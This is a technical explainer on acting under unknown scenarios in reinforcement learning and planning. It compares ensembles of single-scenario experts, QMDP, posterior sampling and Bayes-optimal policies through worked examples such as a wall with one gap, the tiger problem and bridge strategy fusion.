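# Acting under model uncertainty with planners that each assume one scenario, compared with robust and multimodal policies

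## Acting when the scenario is unknown

Decision-making under model uncertainty means choosing actions without knowing which of several possible scenarios is the real one. A standard example is an autonomous car that has to pass a group of pedestrians. The car can sense each person's position and speed but not their destination, which determines whether they will be in front of the car three seconds from now. *PORCA* (2018), a model for driving through crowds, treats each pedestrian's goal as a hidden variable that the car must infer from the person's past movement. Lee, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization*, built a simulated version in which six people cross in front of the car, three from each side, each walking unsteadily towards a destination that the simulator picks at random. The car gains 250 points for reaching the far side and loses 0.1 points per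 time step, which rewards driving fast, but the penalty for a collision grows with the square of the car's speed.

If the car knew every destination in advance, an ordinary motion planner could find a path. One shortcut that takes little computation is therefore to solve each possible scenario as though it were the true one, then combine the results. The practical question behind most research on this problem is how much performance this shortcut loses and which alternatives recover it with a manageable amount of computation.

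### States, beliefs and Bayes' rule

The *state* is the agent's observable situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of everyone on the road. An *action* is what the agent does next. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every situation the agent may face. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an *episode*, which is one run from start to finish. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1; with γ = 1, all rewards count equally. A decision problem described this way is called a Markov decision process, or MDP.

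A *latent scenario*, written φ, is the hidden fact that fixes how the world responds and what it rewards: a pedestrian's goal, the weight of a load, the layout of a building. Each scenario taken alone is an ordinary MDP. The agent has the list of scenarios but cannot see which one holds, so it keeps a *belief* b, a probability for each. When it takes action a in state s and lands in s′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

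$$b'(\phi)=\frac{b(\phi)\,P(s'\mid s,\phi,a)}{\sum_{\phi'}b(\phi')\,P(s'\mid s,\phi',a)}$$

Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to be heading for a bus stop on the left or a shop on the right. People bound for the bus stop take 80% of their steps to the left, and people bound for the shop take 30%. The car observes one step to the left. Multiplying each destination's initial probability by the probability of that step gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the bus stop and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the shop. These sum to 0.55, so the bus stop now has probability 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73. A second step to the left raises it to 0.88.

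The best action can depend on how probable each scenario is, not only on which is most likely. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the classic illustration, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the other gives −100, and listening gives −1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. After one listen, the best guess is right with probability 0.85, but acting on it has an expected reward of 8.5 − 15 = −6.5. After two listens that agree, the probability is 0.97 and the expected reward of opening is about 6.7. Over a long horizon, the optimal policy is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard on one side two more times than on the other. If listening is only 65% reliable, the required margin rises to five.

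A policy that receives only the most likely door cannot follow such a rule, because its input is the same whether that door's probability is 51% or 99%. In *Bayesian Policy Optimization for Model Uncertainty*, Lee, Hou and colleagues (2018) used the same underlying learning algorithm to train this kind of policy and one that receives the full belief on the tiger problem. The policy with the full belief averaged a return of 17.9, while the one with only the most likely door averaged −9.8 because it opened a door too early.

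### The best an uninformed agent can do

Treat the pair (s, b) as the state, and the hidden-scenario problem becomes an MDP again, only a much bigger one. Its solution satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action now through the values of the actions that can follow it:

$$Q(s,b,a)=\sum_{\phi}b(\phi)R(s,\phi,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,b,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',b',a')$$

The left side is the expected return from taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterward. The first term on the right is the immediate reward, averaged over the scenarios according to the belief. The second term adds up the value of the best next action in each possible next state, weighted by that state's probability, which is again averaged over the scenarios. Each value depends on the updated belief b′, so an action that changes nothing in the world can still have a high value if it leads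 to a belief that allows better choices.

The policy that takes the highest-valued action everywhere is *Bayes-optimal*. It needs no separate bonus for curiosity. As Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, put it, such a policy explores only as far as exploring raises the expected return. *Bayes-optimal* is also a weaker title than it sounds. The policy is the best one given the belief, and an agent that had the true scenario in hand might do something quite different and do better. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, note that the informed agent's return is an upper bound. The reason takes one line. Write V for the expected return of policy π in scenario φ:

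$$\sum_{\phi}b(\phi)\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\phi}\;\ge\;\max_{\pi}\sum_{\phi}b(\phi)V^{\pi}_{\phi}$$

On the left, the agent may choose a fresh policy for each scenario. On the right, one policy has to serve them all.

The equation is hard to solve because a full plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations that might occur. In the tiger problem, with two possible sounds and three actions, a four-step plan has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 decision points, so there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, possible plans. Good algorithms discard most of them early, but the number still grows very rapidly with each extra step. The number of scenarios grows quickly too. Six pedestrians with four possible destinations each make 4,096 combinations. The belief may split into a small table for each pedestrian, but the plan can't be split this way because the car has to get past all six at once.

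*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that a known MDP can be solved in time polynomial in its size, but that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete when the state is partly hidden. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Researchers widely doubt that a fast general method exists for such problems.

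Planning is no easier in the worst case when the scenario stays fixed and everything else is in plain view. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) cites a proof that finding the optimal policy in this setting is PSPACE-hard even with the full model given. (The same setting appears in the literature as hidden-model, contextual, multi-model and hidden-parameter MDPs.) The robust objective, which drops the probabilities and scores a policy by its worst scenario, does not help either. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, proved that version PSPACE-complete for finite horizons when the state is also partly hidden. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, found that uncertainty about the observations alone is enough to make the problem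 this hard. They also found some easier cases, such as problems in which every action and observation has a deterministic outcome, which are NP-complete.

These are worst-case results, and many small problems can be solved by hand. Still, *EUBRL* (2025) describes full planning over beliefs as typically intractable because there are too many state-belief pairs to list. Solving a single scenario is often much easier. Lee and colleagues use the term *clairvoyant expert* for a planner or policy that solves one scenario and acts as if that scenario were certain. An *ensemble* is a policy that combines the recommendations of several such experts using a *fusion rule*.

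### A wall with one gap

A smaller problem, similar to the tiger problem, makes the quantities easy to follow. A vehicle faces a wall with one gap, which is on the left or the right with probability 0.5 each. The episode ends when the vehicle goes left, goes right, drives straight on or takes a detour. If it looks or waits, it stays where it is and can act again. There is no discounting.

| Action | Gap on the left | Gap on the right | Average at 50:50 |
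|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| Go right | −100 | 10 | −45 |
| Drive straight | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Look (reveals the gap) | −1 | −1 | −1, then choose again |
| Wait (reveals nothing) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5, then choose again |

An agent that knows where the gap is drives through it and gets a return of 10 in both scenarios. For an agent that doesn't know, the Bellman equation reduces to comparing a few expected returns. Guessing a side has an expected return of −45, and taking the detour has a return of 2. Looking gives a reward of −1, but the updated belief then puts probability 1 on one side, so the next action gives 10 and the total is 9. Waiting gives a reward of −0.5 and leaves the agent with the same choice. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore to look and then drive through the gap, and its return is 1 less than that of the agent that knew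 the location in advance.

Looking is an *information-gathering action*, which is useful because its result tells the scenarios apart. The detour is a *hedging action*, which is acceptable in both scenarios but best in neither. Looking is better if its penalty is below 8, and the detour is better if that penalty is above 8.

The example also shows how much b′ matters in the equation. One common approximation, which *EUBRL* describes under the name *mean MDP*, holds the belief fixed while planning. If the belief is held at 50:50 here, the planner expects to learn nothing from looking, so looking only lowers the expected return. The best remaining action is the detour, and the agent gets 2 instead of the 9 that was available.

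Looking first is better unless the agent is very confident. If the agent assigns probability p to the left side, going left has an expected value of 110p − 100. This exceeds 9, the value of looking first, only when p is above 109/110, or about 99.1%. At 95%, going left is worth 4.5, half as much as looking first.

### One attempt or many

All of this assumes that a crash is penalized even on the agent's first attempt at a scenario. Lee and colleagues (2020) call this the *one-shot* setting. Each episode draws a new scenario, and the agent has no acclimation period in which mistakes go unpenalized. It may have trained on thousands of earlier episodes, from which it can learn how often the gap is on the left, but not where the gap is in the current episode.

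In the repeated setting, the same scenario persists over many episodes, so the agent can make up for a serious mistake in the first episode by using what it learned in later ones. Much of the theory of exploration concerns this setting, including the analysis of *posterior sampling*, in which the agent draws one scenario from its belief, acts for an episode as that scenario's expert would, and then updates its belief. At the wall, posterior sampling amounts to guessing a side. If the vehicle survives crashes and the gap stays put for N episodes, the first episode is worth −45 on average and every later one 10, for a total of 10N − 55. Looking once at the start yields 10N − 1. The difference of 54 points hardly matters over a thousand episodes. If the gap moves each time, however, guessing scores 54 points less than looking in every episode, on average.

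Even in the repeated setting, the loss can be large when there are many scenarios. Lee and colleagues describe a branching path with N possible endpoints, one of which holds a reward of 100 while the others carry a penalty of 10. A sensing action at the start carries a penalty of 0.1 and reveals where the reward is. Posterior sampling never uses it, because the location is already known in any single sampled scenario, so it makes (N − 1)/2 mistakes on average. With 16 endpoints, that is 7.5 mistakes that lose 110 points each, compared with 0.1 points for sensing. Zintgraf and colleagues observed a milder version of this problem in a grid world with a hidden goal. The Bayes-optimal agent matched the fully informed one from the second episode, while posterior sampling needed six episodes.

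Bayes-optimality makes sense in both settings, but the horizon changes, and the best action changes with it. Suppose looking at the wall subtracted 12 from the reward instead of 1. If the agent had only one episode, looking would yield −2 and the detour 2, so it should take the detour. If it had two episodes and the gap were the same in both, looking first would yield 20 − 12 = 8, while two detours would yield 4. A claim that a method "explores well" therefore means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the method had.

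### Two meanings of "multimodal"

The word *multimodal* has two meanings in this literature. A *multimodal task* is one whose scenarios need clearly different behaviour. The wall is such a task because one scenario requires going left, the other requires going right, and no single route through the wall suits both. Lee and colleagues have this sense in mind when they write that latent scenarios "may require vastly different policies".

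A policy has a *multimodal action distribution* when, for a single input, it assigns high probability to several separate actions and little to those in between. A mixture of two experts' steering angles, weighted by a 50:50 belief, has one peak on the left and one on the right. A bell curve fitted to that mixture has a single peak in the middle, so its most likely action at the wall is to drive straight into it.

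Neither property implies the other. The best policy at the wall handles a multimodal task with a single-peaked output at every moment, because it looks first, then goes left or right depending on what it sees. A driver who passes a tree in an open field, sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other, produces a two-peaked distribution even though no scenario is hidden. A network that can represent two peaks can still fail at the wall if it picks one at random without looking.

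## Combining planners that each assume one scenario

To build an ensemble, the designer lists the scenarios and solves each one as if it were certain. At every time step, a Bayes filter updates the belief and a fusion rule combines the experts' outputs into a single action.

### Choosing the scenarios and solving them

Some problems come with a list of possible scenarios. In one simulated test, Lee and colleagues put a robot in front of four doors, each open with probability 0.5, which makes 16 possible patterns of open and closed doors. Each expert assumes one pattern and drives through the nearest door that is open in it, so the 15 patterns with at least one open door need only four routes.

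A continuous parameter has no such list, so the designer has to divide its range into intervals. In another test by Lee and colleagues, a cart must keep a hinged pole upright. The cart's mass is somewhere between 0.5 and 2 kg, and the pole's length is somewhere between 0.5 and 2 m. They divided each range into three intervals and built one expert for the centre of each of the nine resulting squares. Ten intervals per parameter would have required 100 experts, or 10,000 if there had been four unknown parameters instead of two.

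A finer grid helps only if neighbouring experts behave differently and the agent can distinguish their scenarios from its observations. If the expert for a 1.25 kg cart balances a 1.4 kg cart almost as well as an expert built for that mass, splitting the square again gains little. A designer can run each expert in its neighbours' scenarios and merge squares where the return barely drops. Lee and colleagues point out that even infinitely many scenarios may need only a limited number of experts, because many scenarios lead to similar policies, but they leave constructing such a set to future work.

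A third test doesn't use a grid. In it, a robot arm reaches for an object that may stand anywhere on two shelves. The filter continually updates a single estimate of the object's position, and a planner computes a collision-free movement toward it. This works for infinitely many positions, but the planner has to be fast enough to run while the arm is moving, and the method uses only one expert's output at a time.

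How to solve each scenario depends on what the designer knows about it. A motion planner is enough when the map and goal are known, and Lee and colleagues used one for mazes with four or ten possible goals. For the cart and pole, they used a linear-quadratic regulator, an optimal-control method that directly computes the best feedback rule when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. Reinforcement learning needs only a simulator, but it requires a training run for every scenario. These experts don't have to be perfect. The maze experts, for instance, did not account for the penalty for passing through a wrong goal on the way to the right one.

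Two of Lee and colleagues' guidelines apply to almost any ensemble. The ensemble should produce recommendations quickly, because the agent queries it at every step. It must also follow a scenario's expert once the belief has settled on that scenario. Lee and colleagues found that speed often mattered more than the quality of the recommendations, although they were considering ensembles that further training would correct.

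### Keeping the belief up to date

For a finite list of scenarios, Bayes' rule is enough to update the probability of each scenario, provided the designer can specify how probable each observation is in each one. For the object on the shelf, Lee and colleagues used an extended Kalman filter, which tracks a best estimate and its uncertainty instead of a table of probabilities.

Human intentions are harder to infer, because the filter needs a model of how people act. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) models a person who steers a robot arm with joysticks while the robot adds its own motion. It assumes that people mostly steer efficiently, so the probability of a joystick input, given the object they want to reach, falls exponentially with the extra cost the input would add. If a push adds one unit of cost on the way to a cup and none on the way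 to a canteen, it multiplies the odds in favour of the canteen by *e* (about 2.7), which raises the canteen's probability from 50% to about 73%.

Javdani and colleagues updated the belief from the joystick inputs alone, so that the robot's own motion would not count as evidence of what the person wants. If the belief slightly favours the canteen and the arm drifts that way, a filter that compares only the arm's starting point with its current position would count the drift as a sign that the person wants the canteen. The probability would rise and the arm would drift further, which would raise the probability again.

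### Four fusion rules

Write π_φ(s) for the action that the expert for scenario φ recommends in state s. The simplest rule follows the expert for the most probable scenario:

$$a=\pi_{\hat\phi}(s),\qquad \hat\phi=\arg\max_{\phi}b(\phi)$$

This rule needs only one expert at a time and always chooses an action that some expert would take. But it doesn't account for how probable the other scenarios are, the same flaw that led a policy to open the tiger's door too early.

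Where actions are numbers, such as a steering angle or a motor force, the ensemble can average them according to the belief:

$$a=\sum_{\phi}b(\phi)\,\pi_{\phi}(s)$$

The controls then change smoothly instead of jumping when one scenario overtakes another. But the average may be an action that no expert would take. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) raises a closely related objection to systems that blend a person's command with a robot's. The blend can fail catastrophically even when either command alone would have succeeded, because nothing evaluates the combined action before the robot executes it.

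Posterior sampling, the third rule, follows the expert for a scenario drawn from the belief:

$$\tilde\phi\sim b,\qquad a=\pi_{\tilde\phi}(s)$$

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, trace posterior sampling to a 1933 paper by W. R. Thompson and its use in reinforcement learning to a 2000 paper by M. Strens. The agent keeps one sampled model for the whole episode, because redrawing at every step might make it turn left, then right, then left again.

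Osband and colleagues proved that the rule works well over many episodes. Before each episode, the sampled scenario has the same probability distribution as the true one, given everything the agent has observed. On average, then, the return that the agent computes for its sample equals the return that a fully informed agent would get. The agent's expected loss is therefore the gap between what its sampled scenario predicted and what it really earned, and that gap shrinks as observations accumulate. With S states, A actions, episodes of τ steps and T steps in total, the expected total loss grows no faster than

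$$\tau S\sqrt{AT\log(SAT)}$$

This bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step tends to zero. The bound is uninformative for a single episode. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so no agent can lose more than τ in one episode, and the bound is already greater than τ.

The main test was RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which swimming left with the current always works and leads to a small reward, while swimming right often fails but leads to a much larger one. Over 10,000 steps, in episodes of 20, posterior sampling earned about 69 less total reward than the best policy. UCRL2, an algorithm that assumes unfamiliar actions are as good as the data allow, earned about 1,260 less than the best policy.

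Later work has extended posterior sampling beyond small tables of states. *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a method that matches the guarantees of optimistic algorithms such as UCRL2 in much more general problems, but how much computation its sampling step needs is unknown. *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adapts posterior sampling to problems that need neural networks, and *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025) combines it with Q-learning, which learns action values directly.

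The fourth rule averages values instead of actions. Let Q_φ(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a now and then acting optimally in scenario φ. QMDP, which comes from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, picks the action with the highest average:

$$a=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{\phi}b(\phi)\,Q_{\phi}(s,a)$$

The rule needs each expert to score every action, including those the expert would never choose, rather than just recommend one. It can then select an action that is second best in every scenario but best on average.

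### The rules at the wall

For the vehicle in the previous section, the gap is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The first rule has to break the tie, and either choice has an expected return of −45. Posterior sampling also goes left or right, with the same expected return. If full left is −1 and full right is +1, the averaged steering command is 0, and the vehicle drives straight into the wall for a return of −100.

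QMDP uses the action values for an agent that knows where the gap is. That agent would get 10 by driving through, so looking first is worth −1 + 10 = 9, and waiting first is worth −0.5 + 10 = 9.5.

| Action now | Value if the gap is on the left | Value if the gap is on the right | QMDP score at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| Go right | −100 | 10 | −45 |
| Drive straight | −100 | −100 | −100 |
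| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Look | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Waiting has the highest score, so the vehicle waits. Waiting gives it no new information, so the belief stays at 50:50 and the next calculation gives the same result. The vehicle therefore waits forever and loses 0.5 points at each step. After 90 steps it is still in front of the wall and has lost as many points as a guess would have lost on average.

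The first and third rules give different results when the belief is less even. Suppose the gap is on the left with probability 0.9. Following the most probable expert now has an expected return of −1. Posterior sampling still steers right one time in ten, and its expected return is −9.8. The averaged command is −0.8, most of the way to full left, and whether that fits through depends on how wide the gap is. QMDP keeps waiting until the probability of one side exceeds about 99.5%. Looking first would have an expected return of 9 whatever the belief.

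### What QMDP assumes, and how hindsight optimization relates to it

The score for waiting is too high because Q_φ gives the value for an agent that knows the scenario. QMDP uses the real belief to score the first action, then values everything afterward as though the scenario had become known. Javdani and colleagues derive the rule by finding the best return in each scenario and then averaging, instead of averaging first and then choosing the best. This is the larger side of the inequality in the previous section, so QMDP can overestimate a belief's value but never underestimate it. At the wall, waiting is worth 8.5 because the vehicle would still have to look afterward. QMDP values looking correctly but overrates waiting by 1 because it leaves out the penalty for that later look.

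QMDP therefore gives every delay the same credit, whether or not the agent learns anything from it. If waiting subtracted 1.5 points instead of 0.5, it would score 8.5, and the vehicle would look and then drive through the gap, which is the optimal behaviour. The vehicle would do the same if it couldn't wait.

The rule's limits are therefore easy to overstate. In *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018) sensibly warn against using QMDP where information matters. In their example, a tiger problem, the safe door gives 100, the other gives 0, and listening gives −1 and always reveals where the tiger is. They conclude that QMDP would never listen. But if opening a door ends the episode, their own formula gives listening a score of 99 and each door a score of 50, so QMDP would listen once and then open the safe door. Its choice to listen would be right by luck, because it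 would also give 99 to a pause that had the same reward of −1 but provided no information.

Javdani and colleagues use *hindsight optimization* as a synonym for QMDP, but in planning problems with random events the name often refers to a stronger form, in which the planner samples complete futures, including the outcome of every random event, finds the best plan for each future, and averages the results. On a road that may be icy, QMDP assumes the agent will learn how likely a skid is, while the stronger form assumes it will learn whether it will skid. The stronger form's estimate is therefore at least as optimistic as QMDP's, which fits Arora and colleagues' remark that QMDP gives the tighter upper bound. The two give the same values when the scenario is the only unknown and actions have no random outcomes, as at the wall.

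Arora and colleagues also describe hindsight optimization as assuming that the uncertainty cannot change. That description fits the mean MDP from the previous section. The mean MDP leads the vehicle to take the detour at the wall, but under the formula they give for both QMDP and hindsight optimization, the vehicle waits.

### When averaging actions is right

The wall makes averaging look foolish, but there are problems in which it is the best thing to do. Suppose the agent must choose a number u to match a hidden target t, the cost is (u − t)², and t is equally likely to be −1 or +1. The expert for each scenario recommends its own target. Following either one costs 0 half the time and 4 half the time, or 2 on average. The average action, 0, costs 1 in both scenarios. More generally, for any belief over t,

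$$\mathbb{E}[(u-t)^2]=(u-\mathbb{E}[t])^2+\mathrm{Var}(t)$$

The second term does not depend on u, so the best choice is always the mean of the experts' actions. QMDP picks the same action here because the average cost is lowest at the mean.

The two problems differ in how well an action between the experts' recommendations works. With a quadratic cost, a small error adds little penalty, so the middle is a good compromise, but at the wall it is as bad as the worst guess. Balancing a pole is closer to the quadratic case, since a push that is slightly too weak can usually be corrected with a slightly stronger one. Averaging the commands of Lee and colleagues' nine cart-and-pole experts is therefore reasonable.

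Lee and colleagues also give a probabilistic argument for averaging. Suppose each expert recommends a bell curve of actions, with mean μ_φ and standard deviation σ_φ. The action that maximizes the belief-weighted average of the experts' log probabilities is then, for a single control,

$$a^*=\frac{\sum_{\phi}b(\phi)\,\mu_{\phi}/\sigma_{\phi}^2}{\sum_{\phi}b(\phi)/\sigma_{\phi}^2}$$

An expert with a narrower curve gets more weight, and if all the curves are equally wide, the result is the plain average. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic, so this is the matching problem in another form.

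However, the quantity being maximized is only a lower bound on the log probability of the combined distribution. For two equally probable experts with means of −1 and +1 and standard deviations of 0.5, the formula gives the action 0, but the combined distribution is about 3.7 times as high at either mean. The two peaks merge into one at 0 only when the standard deviations reach 1. A designer who averages policies because they are Gaussian should therefore also check how far apart their means are.

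### When an ensemble is enough

An ensemble loses little when the experts agree on the next action. For example, if all of a pedestrian's likely routes leave the left lane free, the car can use that lane without knowing which route the pedestrian will take. An ensemble also does well when ordinary actions reveal the scenario, so the agent has no reason to act just to gather information, and when mistakes are easy enough to correct afterward. The next section explains why the combination rules fail in general when none of these conditions holds.

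Shared autonomy is a favourable case on all three counts. A robot hand that starts far from a group of objects can often move toward all of them at once. The person keeps steering, which gives the robot information without special action on its part, and can correct a wrong movement before it matters. Javdani and colleagues add that people might not welcome the robot deliberately gathering information here. It would have to move its arm to positions where the person's next input would be most revealing, and earlier studies had found that people dislike being treated as a source of answers.

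Their 2015 system used QMDP with one value function per object. Each object had several acceptable grasps, and its value was the value of the best one. To keep the calculation short, they assumed the person would stop steering and the robot would finish alone. The robot then moved in the direction that improved the average value fastest. Far from the objects, this pushes the hand toward each one in proportion to its probability. Midway between two equally likely objects, the pushes cancel and the robot adds no motion. The same cancellation sends the vehicle into the wall, but here the person's next push on the joystick moves the hand and breaks the tie.

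In the user study, ten people with robotics experience each picked up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with the QMDP system and once with a standard system that helped only when it was confident about the goal. With QMDP they finished faster (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). But they did not like it more, and one participant disliked feeling that the robot had "a mind of its own". The average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 for the standard system to 7 for QMDP, although with ten people the difference from the neutral score of 4 was not statistically significant.

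The 2017 study included a harder task, in which people used a robot arm to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so people had to switch modes repeatedly. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 people and analysed the results of 22, who made five attempts each with QMDP, the confidence-based system, the joystick alone and full autonomy. QMDP was faster than the confidence-based system and the joystick alone (p < 0.001 for both). It also had a higher success rate than either, though the difference from the confidence-based system was barely significant (p = 0.0498). This time people ranked QMDP above the confidence-based system (p = 0.006).

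Timing explains the difference. The confidence-based system was uncertain of the goal 69% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its threshold for helping. By then the person had already done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downward. That movement was the same for every bite, so QMDP could help with it from the start. The comparison shows the value of using the whole belief instead of waiting for a confident guess, but neither study included a Bayes-optimal policy, so the results don't show how far QMDP fell short of optimal.

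QMDP also had trouble with camera errors, which better goal prediction would not have fixed. When the camera got a bite's position slightly wrong, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it.

In a third experiment, a robot stamped gift boxes while a person tied ribbons around them. In the model that Javdani and colleagues used, the robot's movements could not reveal which box the person would choose next, so QMDP lost nothing by ignoring information gathering. With QMDP, people spent less time idle and less time in collision with the robot than they did with a system that predicted one goal and committed to it. Results for total completion time were mixed, partly because the committed system could use a faster motion planner once it had chosen a goal.

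## What the combined advice leaves out, and how to measure the loss

If no expert recommends a particular action in the current state, an ensemble that copies one expert can't take that action. This holds whether the ensemble follows the most probable expert or picks one at random, as posterior sampling does. A more accurate belief doesn't help, because the belief only affects which expert the ensemble copies.

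### Why no expert looks or plays safe

Information-gathering actions are usually missing from the experts' recommendations. Write V_φ(s) for the best possible return from state s when the agent knows that the scenario is φ, and c for the penalty for looking. If looking leaves the vehicle where it is and there is no discounting, then

$$Q_{\phi}(s,\text{look})=-c+V_{\phi}(s)<V_{\phi}(s)$$

Not looking is therefore better in every scenario, however small the penalty for looking and however dangerous a wrong guess would be. At the wall, each expert assigns a value of 9 to looking and 10 to driving through its own gap.

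Hedging actions are missing for a similar reason. The detour is worth 2 in both scenarios, but each expert has an action worth 10, so neither recommends the detour. An expert can still recommend a hedge by coincidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the wall has no gap, and left and right each have a 45% chance. The expert for the solid wall recommends the detour, which is also the best choice for a vehicle that can't look. But at this belief, an ensemble that follows the most probable expert never takes the detour, and posterior sampling takes it only 10% of the time.

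Averaging can produce an action that no expert recommends, as when it steers the vehicle straight into the wall. However, the average depends only on the experts' actions and the belief, not on what the vehicle would observe afterward. If sensing is a separate control, with 0 for off and 1 for on, every expert sets it to 0, so the average is 0 too.

In four of Lee and colleagues' six tests, the robot must switch on a sensor to learn about the scenario. Their ensembles would never have done so, so they strengthened the baseline by switching the sensor on with probability 0.5 at every time step. A similar fix at the wall would be to toss a coin at each step to choose between looking and following the most probable expert. The expected return would then be −18.5, which is better than −45 but still much worse than the detour.

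Some of the experts' ordinary actions happen to provide information. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the sensors become more accurate as the robot nears a goal or a door, and crashing into a door reveals whether it is open. If both experts at the wall began by driving 20 metres forward, and the vehicle's camera could make out the gap from 5 metres away, the ensemble would get the information without a detour. How much it learns this way depends on where the experts' routes happen to go.

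### What an observation is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain from seeing an observation before choosing an action. Let V(b) be the best expected return at belief b, and let b^o be the belief after observation o. The value of the observation is

$$\sum_{o}P(o\mid b)\,V(b^{o})-V(b)$$

The value of information is never negative. Arora and colleagues prove this by pointing out that the agent could ignore the observation and act as it would have anyway, leaving its expected return unchanged. At the wall, a vehicle with no other way to look for the gap has an expected return of 2 from the detour, or 10 if someone tells it where the gap is, so the information is worth 8.

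QMDP escapes the argument about missing recommendations because it scores every action in every scenario. If the vehicle could neither look nor wait, QMDP would choose the detour, with a score of 2 against −45 for guessing. But it can't value information. In place of V(b), it uses the average of the experts' values, and the average belief after an observation is always equal to the belief before it:

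$$\sum_{o}P(o\mid b)\sum_{\phi}b^{o}(\phi)V_{\phi}=\sum_{\phi}b(\phi)V_{\phi}$$

The observation no longer appears on the right-hand side, so QMDP assigns every observation a value of zero and scores a perfect camera the same as a broken one. It therefore ranks a useless wait above a look at the wall.

Arora and colleagues call an action *informative* if it leads to an observation but is never part of the best plan for a known scenario. They advise designers to check for such actions before choosing a planner, and this check doesn't require solving the full problem. They also state a minimum loss for planners like QMDP, equal to the value of the information minus the penalty for obtaining it. As written, this minimum can never be above zero, because it measures the value of information against the optimal policy, which already takes the informative action whenever that is worthwhile. Their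 worked example gives a meaningful figure because it uses the approximate planner's return instead of the optimal policy's.

In that example, a drone starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid and looks for a car in one of the eight outer cells. Reaching the car gives 100, each other move gives −1, and climbing gives −2 and reveals where the car is. A drone that knows the location gets 98 on average, and one that climbs first gets 96. Arora and colleagues calculate that hindsight optimization gets only 34.125, which is 61.875 less than climbing first. Their figure matches a loop through three of the outer cells. The movement budget they state would let the drone search at least two more, so the real gap should be smaller, though still large.

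Arora and colleagues' formula gives climbing a score of 96 and moving to a neighbouring cell 96.5, because it assumes that the drone will know where the car is after its first move. If climbing subtracted 1 instead of 2, it would score 97 and the drone would climb. A small error in the scores can therefore cause a large loss, so a designer can't judge the loss by how close the scores are.

### Strategy fusion

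Researchers who wrote card-playing programs ran into the same problem. A bridge player can't see all the cards, so a program can deal the hidden ones at random many times, solve each deal as if every card were face up, and play the card with the best average result. This is the same idea as QMDP, with deals as the scenarios. *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Frank and Basin, 1996) uses bridge to examine search algorithms of this kind and is the usual reference for an error called *strategy fusion*.

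Strategy fusion happens when a planner assumes that a player can act differently in situations that the player can't tell apart. If two histories h and h′ look identical to the player, a real strategy π must satisfy

$$\pi(\cdot\mid h)=\pi(\cdot\mid h')$$

A solver that works with the cards face up breaks this rule, because it finds a separate strategy for each deal. At the wall, the fused strategy is to wait, then go to whichever side has the gap. The vehicle can't do this, because waiting gives it no new information about where the gap is.

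Strategy fusion can also make an option look worse than it is. In an example from *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024), one player can leave the game for a payoff of −0.6 or play rock-paper-scissors. The opponent has to choose without seeing the first player's move, and its best strategy is to pick each option equally often, so playing is worth 0 on average. A search that solves the game separately for each first move lets the opponent answer rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. Playing then seems to be worth −1, so the first player leaves and gets −0.6 instead of an average of 0.

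The error also spreads backward through a plan, because a wrong value for a late decision distorts the estimates for earlier ones (*Combining Prediction of Human Decisions with ISMCTS in Imperfect Information Games*, 2017). Information-set Monte Carlo tree search was developed to address this by searching over what a player knows instead of over separate deals.

*GIB* (2011), which describes a bridge program of the same name, acknowledges that this kind of sampling never suggests a play just to gather information. The program tends to put off important decisions. Delaying often reveals some information, because the other players keep playing cards, but usually much less than a play chosen to gather it. *Lifting Model Sampling for General Game Playing* reports that a competition for programs that play unfamiliar games with hidden information confirmed this weakness.

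*Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank et al., 1998) measured the effect on a large set of bridge problems. Sampling with the cards face up solved 66% of them, and a new method called payoff-reduction minimaxing solved over 95%. The new method also revealed five errors in the expert text the problems came from. Textbook problems probably contain more of these difficulties than ordinary deals, so the gap in normal play may be smaller.

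### A loss without any missing information

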